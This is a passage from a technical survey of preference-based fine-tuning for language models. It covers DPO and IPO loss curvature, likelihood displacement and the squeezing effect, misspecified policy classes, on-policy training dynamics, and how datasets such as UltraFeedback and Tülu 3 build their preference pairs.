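The coverage constant, C, compares reward errors on the benchmark's responses with those on the data. The curvature, c, measures how quickly the loss rises as the reward gap moves away from its best value. Where the loss is nearly flat, a large error in the gap barely raises it, so a low loss is weak evidence of a good policy. The logistic loss has a curvature of 0.25 at a reward gap of 0 and 0.16 at a gap of log 4, and its curvature falls exponentially as the gap grows further. The squared loss has a curvature of 2 everywhere.

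The theorem assumes that some policy in the class minimises the loss on every pair, and that all log ratios stay within a fixed range. It also doesn't bound the shortfall in J, which depends on the reverse KL. If a policy gives 5% of its probability to responses that π* never produces, and is otherwise proportional to π*, its forward KL is only 0.05 but its reverse KL is infinite.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the prediction on TL;DR summaries with a 770-million-parameter model. They used a larger language model to compare the trained policies' summaries with those of the starting policy. Preference for the trained policy rose at a similar rate with both losses, but it collapsed after about 2,000 steps with the logistic loss and stayed high with the squared loss. The table gives their measurements from the end of training, with the starting policy as the reference.

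| Loss | Average change in log odds within a pair | Curvature there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic (DPO) | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Squared (IPO) | 4.7 | 2.0 |

With equal C and ε, this difference in curvature makes the main term of the bound about 55 times larger for DPO. The first figure also shows that extreme reward gaps arise in real networks. The DPO runs used a β of 0.1, so the average implicit reward gap was 7.3, which implies that labellers would choose the preferred response 99.9% of the time. By contrast, two labellers in Ouyang and colleagues' study agreed on about 73% of comparisons.

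The team used a β of 0.1 for the logistic loss because it worked best there, and reported the squared loss at 0.5, although the squared loss's results varied little with β. Stopping DPO at 2,000 steps would also have avoided the collapse, so the clearest advantage of the squared loss in this experiment is stability. The log probabilities of both responses in the training pairs fell under both losses, but far more steeply with the logistic loss.

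### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss permits this because it depends only on the difference between two log ratios. If the log probability of the preferred response falls by 10 and that of the rejected one falls by 15, the loss improves exactly as much as if the first had risen by 5 and the second had not changed. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log probability of preferred responses falls while the loss decreases. They class it as benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and as catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

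An update on a preference pair can lower the probability of that pair's preferred response only if responses share parameters. A language model computes each token's logit as the inner product of a hidden vector, which represents the text so far, and the token's unembedding, a fixed-length vector. Training on a pair of single-token responses moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This also raises the logit of any other token whose unembedding points in that direction.

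A one-dimensional example shows how training can make a token of opposite meaning more likely. Suppose "Yes" is at +1, "No" is at −1 and "Never" is at −2, and the model is trained to prefer "No" to "Never". Subtracting the position of "Never" from that of "No" gives −1 − (−2) = +1, which points towards "Yes". The table shows the effect of moving the hidden vector by one unit.

| | Yes | No | Never |
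| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| After | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.03 |

The odds of "No" to "Never" have risen from 8.5 to 23, so the loss has fallen as intended, but "Yes" is now six times as likely as before.

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred one-word answers to prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

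| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability | Notable gains elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |

In the last row the displacement is large but benign. Earlier papers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between training examples or tokens, or the initial fine-tuning. None of these is necessary, since displacement occurs here with one prompt and one token, and the team found similar results without the initial fine-tuning. Replacing DPO with IPO didn't prevent it.

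For longer responses, Razin and colleagues' theory says that displacement is worse when the model represents the two responses similarly. They measure this with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Add up the hidden vectors at every position of the preferred response to get H⁺, and do the same for the rejected response to get H⁻. Then

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

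One forward pass over the dataset is enough to score every pair. The team trained models on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and sets with higher scores always caused more severe displacement. Training on the lowest-scoring pairs raised the log probability of preferred responses. Edit distance, which an earlier paper proposed as a warning sign, did not predict displacement. The raw score depends on length, since high-scoring pairs tend to have a longer rejected response, so the team used a length-normalised version to filter data.

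Their safety experiment shows that displacement can make a chat model refuse fewer unsafe prompts. They sampled two responses per unsafe prompt from Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most such prompts. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. For more than 70% of prompts both responses were refusals, so a general-purpose reward model chose between them. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, yet DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on held-out prompts.

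Many of these pairs also combine displacement with the single-label problem. Two refusals are equally good by the experiment's own standard, so the correct reward gap between them is zero. Forcing a choice turns the tie into a unanimous preference, and the loss then pushes their rewards apart without limit. Breaking the ties at random gave similar results. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalised CHES scores, whose responses differ clearly, raised refusal rates and worked better than training on the full dataset. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but beyond that refusal rates fell again.

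### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trace falling probabilities to another mechanism, the gradient that lowers the rejected response's probability. A gradient step that makes one token less likely lowers its logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that other token's current probability. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, one step of size 1 against the last token changes them to about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The most likely token gains about 0.10, nearly all of it from the two middle tokens, because the rejected token had at most 0.01 to lose.

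Ren and Sutherland prove for logistic regression that the rejected label always loses probability and the most likely of the other labels always gains probability. They call this the squeezing effect. The effect is stronger when the distribution is already concentrated on a few tokens and when the rejected token is already unlikely. Rejected responses written by another model are often unlikely under the policy, so off-policy pairs are especially prone to it.

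Ren and Sutherland ran their tests on Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, with 5,000 preference pairs from each of two public datasets. Every 25 updates, they measured the log probabilities of the training responses and related texts, including paraphrases of both responses, for 500 prompts. All of these fell during DPO. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the log probability of the most likely next token at each position in the preferred response. The sum over positions rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, faster than the preferred response's log probability had risen during supervised fine-tuning (−130 to −90). These tokens don't form a response that the model would generate, because each is predicted from the preferred response up to that point, not from the earlier tokens in the series. The rise shows that the next-token distributions became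 much more concentrated, which Ren and Sutherland suggest may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

The proposed remedy is to run supervised fine-tuning on both the preferred and rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected responses are no longer unlikely. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than the baseline, winning 47% of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. After six epochs, these rates fell to 67% and 54%. The extra fine-tuning also changes the policy from which DPO starts, so reduced squeezing may not explain the whole gain.

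The squeezing effect doesn't explain Razin and colleagues' one-token experiments. When both responses are single tokens after the same prompt, the upward push on the preferred token and the downward push on the rejected one contain the same probability-weighted term with opposite signs, so it cancels, leaving only the difference between the two unembeddings. In longer responses, the terms no longer cancel once the texts diverge, so both mechanisms can operate.

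Ren and Sutherland suggest the squeezing effect as one reason on-policy DPO works better than off-policy DPO, since a policy assigns higher probability to rejected responses it generated itself. But Razin and colleagues trained models on refusal pairs sampled from those same models, and likelihood displacement still halved Llama's refusal rate. Sampling pairs from the starting policy can weaken the squeezing effect, though it also tends to produce two similar responses.

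### When displacement helps and when it harms

Maximising J can require lowering the probability of a preferred response, as it did for response B in the earlier three-response example. With β = 0.1 instead of 1, B's probability should fall from 0.30 to about 0.00007. If the dataset contains only mediocre responses, lowering the probability of both responses in a pair can be right, and Song and colleagues showed that the lost probability can go to a better response that nobody sampled.

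Displacement does the most harm when the preferred response is already close to the best available and its neighbours are not. A refusal to an unsafe prompt is an example, since most other responses comply. Displacement does less harm in general instruction-following, because many different responses are acceptable. Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's success on such tasks that displacement there is often benign. Their theory can be used to identify the pairs at risk, but generally not to predict whether the responses that gain probability will be good ones.

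A common safeguard adds a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss, which directly rewards a high probability for the preferred response. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the term kept refusal rates from falling, although filtering the data raised them further. Huang and colleagues show that the term can't replace coverage by constructing a problem in which the shortfall of DPO with this term shrinks no faster than 1/log n for n comparisons. At that rate, halving the shortfall left after 1,000 comparisons takes a million comparisons.

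Work from 2025 and 2026 supports the finding that the rejected response's gradient can cause these failures, and clarifies when it does. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds that squeezing occurs in models that handle both images and text when they train on "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already distinguishes well. The weighting factor in the DPO gradient should suppress the gradient from such pairs, but often leaves too much of the rejected response's part. The paper attributes the fault to this unregulated gradient, not to preference optimisation as such.

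*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to the same gradient, which makes errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most. It proposes an optimiser that penalises this curvature. The paper treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same effect, which is too broad because the one-token experiments show displacement without the squeezing term.

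This gradient still needs monitoring when the samples are fresh. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends Ren and Sutherland's analysis to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an on-policy method that scores several responses to the same prompt against one another. The paper derives a score for identifying harmful tokens before each update.

### What a practitioner can measure

The simplest way to check whether the policy has learned preferences or memorised labels is to measure the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. With 1,000 pairs, this is accurate to within about three percentage points. Because labellers disagree, 75% may be close to the maximum, and training accuracy far above that suggests memorisation.

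The DPO loss on the same held-out pairs is more sensitive than accuracy, which ignores the size of the gap. If labellers prefer the better response in every pair 80% of the time, a policy with the correct gap of 1.39 has a held-out loss of 0.50. A policy with a gap of 7.3, the average in Agarwal and colleagues' DPO runs, has a loss of 1.46. Both have an accuracy of 80%, but the second loss is about twice the untrained policy's loss of 0.69. If the held-out loss rises while the training loss falls, the options are to stop earlier, use a loss with a finite target or collect more labels. For on-policy training, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* suggests collecting extra labels at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters.

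Tracking the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses separately takes almost no extra compute, since DPO already calculates both. Their difference alone would not reveal displacement. A fall in both is a reason to look further but not proof of harm. A single response with a log probability of −130 has practically no probability to lose, so its fall matters only if similar responses also become less likely. Ren and Sutherland's paraphrases offer a way to check this, and the log probability of the most likely next token shows whether the distribution is becoming too concentrated.

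Neither measure shows what the policy now produces instead. Finding out requires sampling new responses from the policy, which also give a direct estimate of the reverse KL. Averaging the log ratios over the training responses can be badly misleading. In the "Yes", "No" and "Never" example, the log ratios of the two training responses are −0.23 and −1.23, which might suggest that the policy has not taken up anything new. The true reverse KL is 0.33, and all of the positive contribution comes from "Yes", which is not one of the training responses. The KL measures the size of the shift but not its quality, so a person or a judge model also has to read a sample of the new responses. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, the DPO loss fell as intended, but the failure showed up in the refusal rate on generated responses.

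## When the preference model or the policy class is wrong

More comparisons and better coverage can fix many of the failures described so far, but they don't help if no reward explains the labellers' choices or if the network cannot represent π*. In both cases, the weights μ gives to different pairs determine which pairs the policy fits best, even with unlimited data and exact optimisation.

### Preferences that no reward explains

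Suppose labellers prefer C to A 55% of the time, C to B 55% of the time, and B to A 90% of the time. C is preferred to both A and B more often than not, but no Bradley–Terry rewards fit these numbers, because if B's reward is far above A's and C's is slightly above B's, labellers should prefer C to A more than 90% of the time. Labellers who judge different pairs by different criteria could make such choices.

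Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, derive a condition that holds at the minimum of the DPO loss when the policy has one logit per response. Write P_ij for the true probability that response i beats response j. Then, for every i,

$$\sum_j \mu_j P_{ij}=\sum_j \mu_j\,\sigma(\hat r_i-\hat r_j)$$

The implicit reward must predict each response's average win rate against opponents from μ, but it need not predict any single match-up correctly. The table applies this condition to the example, with a uniform reference policy. Each policy is written as the probabilities of A, B and C.

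| μ over A, B, C | B's implicit reward minus A's | C's minus A's | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 1.16 | 0.80 | 0.16, 0.50, 0.35 | 0.00, 0.97, 0.03 |
| 0.10, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.16, 0.41, 0.43 | 0.00, 0.40, 0.60 |

With uniform sampling, B ranks first because it beats A by a wide margin. When A is rarely sampled, B loses most of that advantage and C overtakes it. If β is small, this modest change in implicit reward produces a very different policy.

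Chen and colleagues prove that the DPO optimum is the same for every μ with full support if and only if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The model is necessary because, when μ concentrates on two responses, the optimal policy must match the preference between them. A policy that is optimal for every μ must therefore match the preference for every pair, which is possible only if the preferences are Bradley–Terry. The optimum depends only slightly on μ when the preferences are close to Bradley–Terry, but the theorem doesn't quantify this dependence.

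Chen and colleagues also study when the policy learned by IPO ranks responses in the same order as labellers do. IPO's optimum multiplies the reference probability of response i by exp(Σ_j μ_j P_ij/β) and then normalises. With a uniform reference, no single μ guarantees for all preferences that a response which beats all others gets the highest probability. Some μ does achieve this for any given set of preferences, and the proof uses distributions that favour the better responses. For some preferences without cycles, the choice of μ can put the best response in any position except last. Every μ preserves the order if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that a response beats a rival far below it in the ranking at least as often as it beats a closer one. Bradley–Terry preferences have this property, but those in the example above do not.

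These ranking results also hold for DPO. The right-hand side of the condition above is the same increasing function of r̂_i for every response, so DPO's implicit reward ranks responses by average win rate against μ, as IPO does.

### Why on-policy sampling can concentrate the policy

With IPO, μ matters even when the Bradley–Terry model holds. For responses A, B and C with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, C's average win rate is 0.204 higher than B's under uniform sampling. If the samples come from (0.18, 0.29, 0.53), the optimum of J in the earlier example, the gap grows to 0.216. This is because A becomes a rarer opponent, and A distinguishes C from B least, since both usually beat it. With β = 0.1, IPO then multiplies the odds of C to B by 8.7 instead of 7.7.

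Chen and colleagues prove a general version for strongly transitive preferences. If the win rates meet a further condition, moving μ towards higher-ranked responses widens the gap between two responses. The condition tends to hold near the top of the ranking, but it fails here for A and B, whose gap narrows from 0.204 to 0.188. So on-policy sampling tends to widen the gaps between good responses, but it doesn't make the policy more extreme everywhere.

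For DPO, the paper states the weaker result that a small shift of μ towards uniform sampling, or towards the lowest-ranked response, reduces a weighted sum of the gaps in implicit reward. It states this for any preferences, which cannot be right, because μ has no effect under Bradley–Terry preferences. The proof also neglects terms that are small only if the gaps are already large. For DPO, the claim that on-policy sampling concentrates the policy can therefore hold only if preferences violate the Bradley–Terry model, and even then the theory is approximate.

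### Oscillation and collapse over repeated rounds

On-policy training repeats this process, since each round's policy supplies the next round's pairs. Chen and colleagues model the rounds with two parameters. The first, λ, is the share of samples that comes from the current policy, with the rest coming from a fixed distribution. The second, α, controls how closely the reference follows the policy. Setting α = 0 keeps the original reference, and α = 1 replaces it with the latest policy every round. In their model, each round minimises the population loss exactly.

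Now suppose preferences form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 1/2 + a. With a uniform reference, the uniform policy is a fixed point. In terms of β as the strength of the KL penalty (the paper uses its inverse), each round multiplies a small departure from the fixed point by

$$\sqrt{\alpha^2+\frac{16\,a^2\lambda^2}{3\,\beta^2}}\ \text{ for DPO},\qquad \sqrt{\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\,\beta^2}}\ \text{ for IPO}$$

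If this factor exceeds 1, the policy circles the fixed point without settling. With preferences of 60% (a = 0.1), fully on-policy sampling and the original reference, DPO oscillates for any β below 0.23 and IPO for any β below 0.058. At β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, each round multiplies the size of a deviation from the fixed point by 2.3 with DPO and by 0.58 with IPO. If the reference also follows the policy completely, both methods are unstable at every β.

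Chen and colleagues also prove that the rounds converge when β is large enough, but the DPO guarantee is very conservative. With three responses, α = 0 and half the samples from a fixed uniform source, it requires β above 72. The IPO guarantee is much tighter. In the 60% cycle with fully on-policy sampling, it requires β above 0.087.

When preferences have a clear order, the policy can collapse, putting nearly all its probability on one response. For DPO under Bradley–Terry preferences, the moving reference causes this collapse, not the on-policy samples. If the reference stays fixed (α = 0), every round returns the same π*, wherever the pairs came from. If the reference follows the policy completely (α = 1), the changes accumulate, and T rounds are equivalent to one round with a penalty of β/T. In the earlier example with β = 1, the probability of C is 0.53 after one round and 0.99 after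 five. For values of α in between, the policy converges to the result of a single round with a penalty of (1 − α)β. Chen and colleagues prove that at α = 1 the policy collapses under both methods when preferences are strictly ordered and strongly transitive.

To test the dynamics, the team used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people scored responses on several attributes. For each pair of the four responses to a prompt, the team picked an attribute at random and converted the score difference into a preference probability. After filtering, 118 sets of preferences contained a cycle and 4,924 were strongly transitive. Over 3,000 rounds of IPO, oscillation in the cyclic sets and concentration in the ordered ones both increased with α and with λ/β. The main experiments iterate a formula for a policy over four responses, so they don't show whether a language model, which doesn't reach the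 exact optimum each round, would oscillate. Cycles also made up only about 2% of the retained sets, even though each set mixed attributes.

### A policy class that cannot express the reward

The optimum also depends on μ if labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly but the network can't represent π*. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, describe the result as a projection. The policies that a network can represent give a limited set of implicit rewards, 𝓡. If the dataset compares y with y′ on n(y, y′) occasions, DPO finds

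$$\hat r_{\text{DPO}}=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \sum_{y,y'} n(y,y')\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y\succ y')\,\|\,p_r(y\succ y')\big)$$

Here p* is the true preference probability and p_r is the probability under reward r. If 𝓡 contains the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, the counts determine which member of 𝓡 is closest.

Gopalan and colleagues give an example with a uniform reference and three responses, labelled A, B and C as before, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The policy has a single parameter θ and sets the three logits to 0, θ and −θ, so it can't raise B's logit without lowering C's. In their dataset, nearly all pairs compare A with B. The other rows of the table apply the same calculation to different data, with β = 1.

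| Pairs | θ | A | B | C | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly all A with B | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| Nearly all B with C | −0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 1.12 |
| Nearly all A with C | −2.00 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 1.09 |
| All three equally | −0.43 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 1.11 |
| Fresh pairs from the current policy | −0.87 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 1.15 |
| None (best policy in the class) | −1.00 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 1.15 |

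The untrained policy has a J of 1. When most pairs compare A with B, B is correctly preferred, and the policy can raise B's probability relative to A's only by raising θ, which makes C, the best response, the least likely of the three. Expected reward falls from 1 to 0.85, whereas the policy that maximises J under the true reward cannot have a lower expected reward than the reference.

The reference policy gives every response a probability of one third, the data are unlimited and the optimisation is exact, so neither poor coverage nor noise causes this failure. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not enough for DPO to reach the best policy. This is consistent with Song and colleagues' guarantee, which also requires the error in the implicit reward to be small, a requirement that no policy in this class meets.

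In this example, fresh on-policy pairs give a J of 1.152, close to the 1.154 of the best policy in the class. As the policy learns to favour C, comparisons involving C become more common, so the projection gives more weight to the responses that matter for J.

### AuxDPO: letting the reward leave the policy class

Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction, AuxDPO, that works without new samples. It adds an auxiliary variable δ to the implicit reward of each response, fits the sum to the preferences, and discards δ after training. If δ were unrestricted, it could explain all the labels and leave the policy unchanged. AuxDPO therefore requires

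$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]=0$$

At the reference, the gradient of J is the average of reward times ∇log π, so adding such a δ to the reward leaves the gradient unchanged. When β is large, the best policy stays close to the reference, so two rewards that differ by such a δ have almost the same best policy in the class.

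In the example, the condition forces B and C to have the same δ. Only θ can then account for the reward gap between them, so θ = −0.5/β regardless of the mix of pairs. This is also the best θ in the limit of large β. At β = 1, however, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.5, where J is 1.12, while the best θ is −1.00, where J is 1.15. Several of the DPO experiments described earlier used a β of 0.05 or 0.1, far below the range in which the theorem applies.

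A dataset of n pairs has 2n auxiliary variables, and Gopalan and colleagues note that n is typically much smaller than the number of network parameters. If the gradients for those 2n responses are linearly independent, the condition computed on the dataset has only the solution δ = 0, which is ordinary DPO. For large models, the practical algorithm applies the condition to each batch as a soft penalty and keeps δ from becoming zero, so the theorem doesn't directly explain its results.

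Those results are still good. The team trained three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, either on part of the benchmark used for testing or on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. One benchmark was MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, where right answers counted as preferred responses and wrong answers as rejected ones. The table gives the accuracy of the answers that Llama-3.1-8B generated.

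| Training data | Before training | DPO | IPO | AuxDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 52.0% |

A separate test measured whether the model scores the preferred response above the rejected one. AuxDPO improved on DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data. The advantage was particularly clear when the team trained only the last layer or a small adapter, as the theory predicts for a restricted policy class. But AuxDPO also helped when all parameters were trainable, where limited capacity is a less obvious explanation. The auxiliary variables may also absorb noisy labels, and the benchmarks can't separate that effect from the correction of the projection.

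### Which method benefits from which error

RLHF with a correct reward model avoids the projection problem, because its second stage searches the available policies for the one with the highest J. But it can still do badly if the reward model is wrong. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compare RLHF and DPO with unlimited data and exact optimisation, measuring J under the true reward.

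| What the models can represent | Method with the higher J |
| --- | --- |
| The true reward and π* | Tie |
| The true reward but not π* | RLHF, or a tie |
| π* but not the true reward | DPO, or a tie |
| Neither, with the same set of rewards open to both methods | Tie, though online DPO can beat both |
| Neither, with more rewards open to one method | Either |

One of their constructions shows how the advantage switches. Two good responses have a reward of 1 and a bad one has a reward of 0. The bad response's feature vector is halfway between those of the good ones, so its linear score must be the average of theirs. The reference policy is uniform and β is 0.1.

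If this restriction applies only to the policy, the reward model learns the true reward, and RLHF finds a policy that nearly always gives one of the good responses, with a J of about 0.89. DPO stays at the reference, with a J of 0.67, because raising the implicit reward of one good response lowers that of the other. If the restriction applies only to the reward model, that model gives all three responses the same score, so RLHF stays at the reference, with a J of 0.67. DPO reaches π*, which almost never gives the bad response and has a J of 0.96.

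Online sampling doesn't always make up for a restricted policy. Shi and colleagues give a numerical example in which online DPO remains worse than RLHF even with the PILAF sampler. The remaining gap can be tiny, like the 0.002 difference in the one-parameter example above.

It is uncertain which error is more common in practice. Reward models are often smaller than policies, which favours DPO. Shi and colleagues point to InstructGPT, which used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for a policy with 175 billion. But the policy has a harder function to learn. At each token, π* reweights the reference according to the rewards of all possible continuations. Suppose a response has two tokens, β is 1, and the reward depends only on the second token, which earns 1 if it is good and 0 otherwise. The reference continues with a good token 90% of the time after a first token X, but only 10% of the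 time after Y. π* therefore raises the odds of X to Y by a factor of 2.2. A reward model can ignore the first token, but a policy has to learn how its value depends on the reference's continuations.

Shi and colleagues tested the predictions on GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) with safety prompts, using another trained model as the true reward. They compared RLHF with online DPO, not with DPO on a fixed dataset. RLHF did better when they froze half of the policy's layers and gave it the true reward. Online DPO did better when they trained only the last layers of the reward model, whether or not they also restricted the policy. The results agree with the theory, but capacity wasn't the only difference between the conditions, because the weak reward model learned from a fixed dataset while online DPO kept receiving preferences on new responses.

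### Does DPO minimise the forward KL?

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, explain the effect of a restricted policy class in terms of KL direction. Maximising J minimises the reverse KL from the policy to π*, as the derivation of π* showed, but they argue that DPO minimises the forward KL, KL(π* ‖ π). If the policy class contains π*, then π* minimises both. Otherwise, the reverse KL favours a policy that concentrates on some of the responses π* prefers, while the forward KL favours one that covers them all, even if poor responses then gain probability.

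The example with two good responses and a bad one halfway between them fits this description. The best policy under the reverse KL concentrates on one good response. The forward KL is lowest at the reference, and DPO also stays there, which leaves a third of the probability on the bad response.

However, the theorem applies to a generalised loss, not the ordinary DPO loss. It assumes that each prompt has K responses from the supervised fine-tuned model, that a reward model gives soft labels rather than picking a single winner, and that K tends to infinity. The simple statement of the theorem also requires moving β, which in ordinary DPO multiplies the policy's log ratio. The theorem then compares the optimum for β = 1 with a blend of the policy and the reference.

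Interpreting DPO as minimising the forward KL is only approximate when it trains on pairs. In the one-parameter example with β = 1, the forward KL is lowest at θ = −0.68 and the reverse KL at θ = −1.00. DPO ends at θ = −0.43 when trained on equal numbers of each pair, even though the preferences are exact and the pairs match uniform sampling from the reference. The forward-KL interpretation correctly predicts that DPO spreads its probability too widely here, but not which policy it reaches.

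Ji and colleagues propose efficient exact optimisation (EXO), which reverses the KL direction while still using samples from the fine-tuned model. They trained Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR summaries and used GPT-4 to compare its summaries with those from the fine-tuned model and with the human-preferred summaries in the dataset.

| Training signal | Method | Wins against fine-tuned model | Wins against preferred summaries |
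| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference pairs | DPO | 57.0% | 30.5% |
| Preference pairs | EXO | 83.0% | 55.0% |
| Reward model | DPO, soft labels | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Reward model | PPO | 77.0% | 52.0% |
| Reward model | EXO | 88.5% | 64.0% |

In the comparison on preference pairs, DPO and EXO differ in their labels as well as in KL direction. EXO replaces each label with probabilities of 1 − ε and ε, which gives every pair a finite target, whereas DPO's target for a single label is infinite. The reward-model rows are a better test because both methods use soft labels there, and EXO still leads DPO by 18.5 points when each is compared with the fine-tuned model. On a separate task of writing positive film reviews, DPO with soft labels did better with four responses per prompt than ordinary DPO did with pairs, but its performance fell with eight. Ji and colleagues attribute the decline to the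 forward KL, which the loss approximates more closely as the number of responses grows.

### Ranking responses outside the dataset

Any error in how the implicit reward ranks new responses directly affects the DPO policy. Swamy and colleagues' equivalence result assumes that an implicit reward and a separate reward model can represent the same functions, but in practice the two have different structures. A separate reward model usually processes the whole response and outputs one number through a linear layer, while the implicit reward sums log ratios over individual tokens.

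Shi and colleagues prove that this difference can make the implicit reward harder to learn. They study two-token responses whose true reward depends on only k of d features. After n comparisons, a reward model trained with a penalty that favours sparse solutions has an error of at most order √(k log d/n). DPO's error is at least of order d/n, because its target also depends on the reference and is therefore dense. With k = 10, d = 10,000 and n = 100,000, and ignoring constants, these bounds are 0.03 and 0.10. But d/n falls faster as n grows, so beyond about a million comparisons the bounds no longer show an advantage for the reward model. The theorem also bounds error only on the training pairs, so it concerns the amount of data needed, not generalisation to new kinds of response.

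Shi and colleagues trained a separate reward model and an implicit reward from the same GPT-2-large model on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. One set of labels recorded which response was better overall, and the other recorded which was safer. Both rewards reached at least 85% accuracy on the training data, but the separate reward model outperformed the implicit one on both sets of labels when there were fewer samples.

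Shi and colleagues cite *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) as evidence from newer models. It compared the two kinds of reward on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, using UltraFeedback and a dataset of mathematical problems, and they report that DPO learned the reward less well. The results of both studies favour a separate reward model, though only the GPT-2-large experiment varied the number of comparisons. Neither result shows how large the resulting difference in J would be, which also depends on how far the policy moves towards the responses that the two rewards rank differently.

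## Where preference pairs come from in practice

The DPO paper's procedure is to sample both responses from π_ref and have people choose the better one. In widely used datasets, models other than π_ref usually write many or all of the responses, and a language model often judges them. In some recent datasets, the response from the larger of two models automatically counts as better, without any comparison.

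Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, but that people took until about that autumn to work out the right data and settings.

### UltraFeedback and Tülu 3

UltraFeedback, a dataset from 2023, contains responses from a pool of language models, judged by another language model. When a team trains a newer model on it, none of the responses come from that model's own reference model. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, for example, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used part of it to train two Llama 3 models released in 2024.

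The pairs for Tülu 3, a family of openly documented models built on Llama 3, are partly on-policy. According to Geng and colleagues, the Tülu team started from 271,000 prompts and generated responses with strong models such as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct. GPT-4o scored the responses, and the highest-scoring one became the chosen (preferred) response and a lower-scoring one the rejected response. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the models that generated the responses as a mixture of on-policy and off-policy. The data do not record which model wrote each response, so the on-policy share is unclear.

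### Four departures from the assumed procedure

These datasets depart from the assumed procedure in up to four ways, which affect different premises of the DPO derivation.

| Departure | What it can break | What it leaves intact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other models write the responses | Coverage | The Bradley–Terry model |
| Chosen and rejected responses have different sources | The link between labels and the true reward, if the source decides the label | The number of comparisons |
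| The best and worst of several samples form the pair | The Bradley–Terry model, if the same scores select and label the pair; coverage of middling responses | The number of comparisons |
| A reward model or AI judge supplies the labels | The link between labels and people's preferences | Coverage |

None of them changes which policies the network can represent or directly affects whether optimisation reaches the minimum, although some pairs make the loss harder to minimise.

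Sampling responses from other models can improve coverage or reduce it. *Large Language Model Post-Training* points out that off-policy data can expose a model to behaviour it does not yet reliably produce. A stronger model may often give a good response that the reference model gives once in a million samples. But if π* favours responses that none of the other models produce, the pairs contain little direct evidence about those responses.

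Taking the two responses in a pair from different sources does no harm in itself if the labeller compares them without knowing who wrote them. But if the source decides the label, the labels record which model wrote a response instead of how good it is.

Pairing the best and worst samples can exaggerate preferences. Suppose a labeller ranks four responses, one of which beats each of the others 80% of the time, while those three are equally good. Under the ranking version of the Bradley–Terry model, when the better response and a given other response take first and last place, in either order, the better one is first 95% of the time. A dataset of such pairs implies a reward gap of 3.0, instead of the 1.39 implied by the 80% win rate. New, independent labels for the selected pairs would remove this bias.

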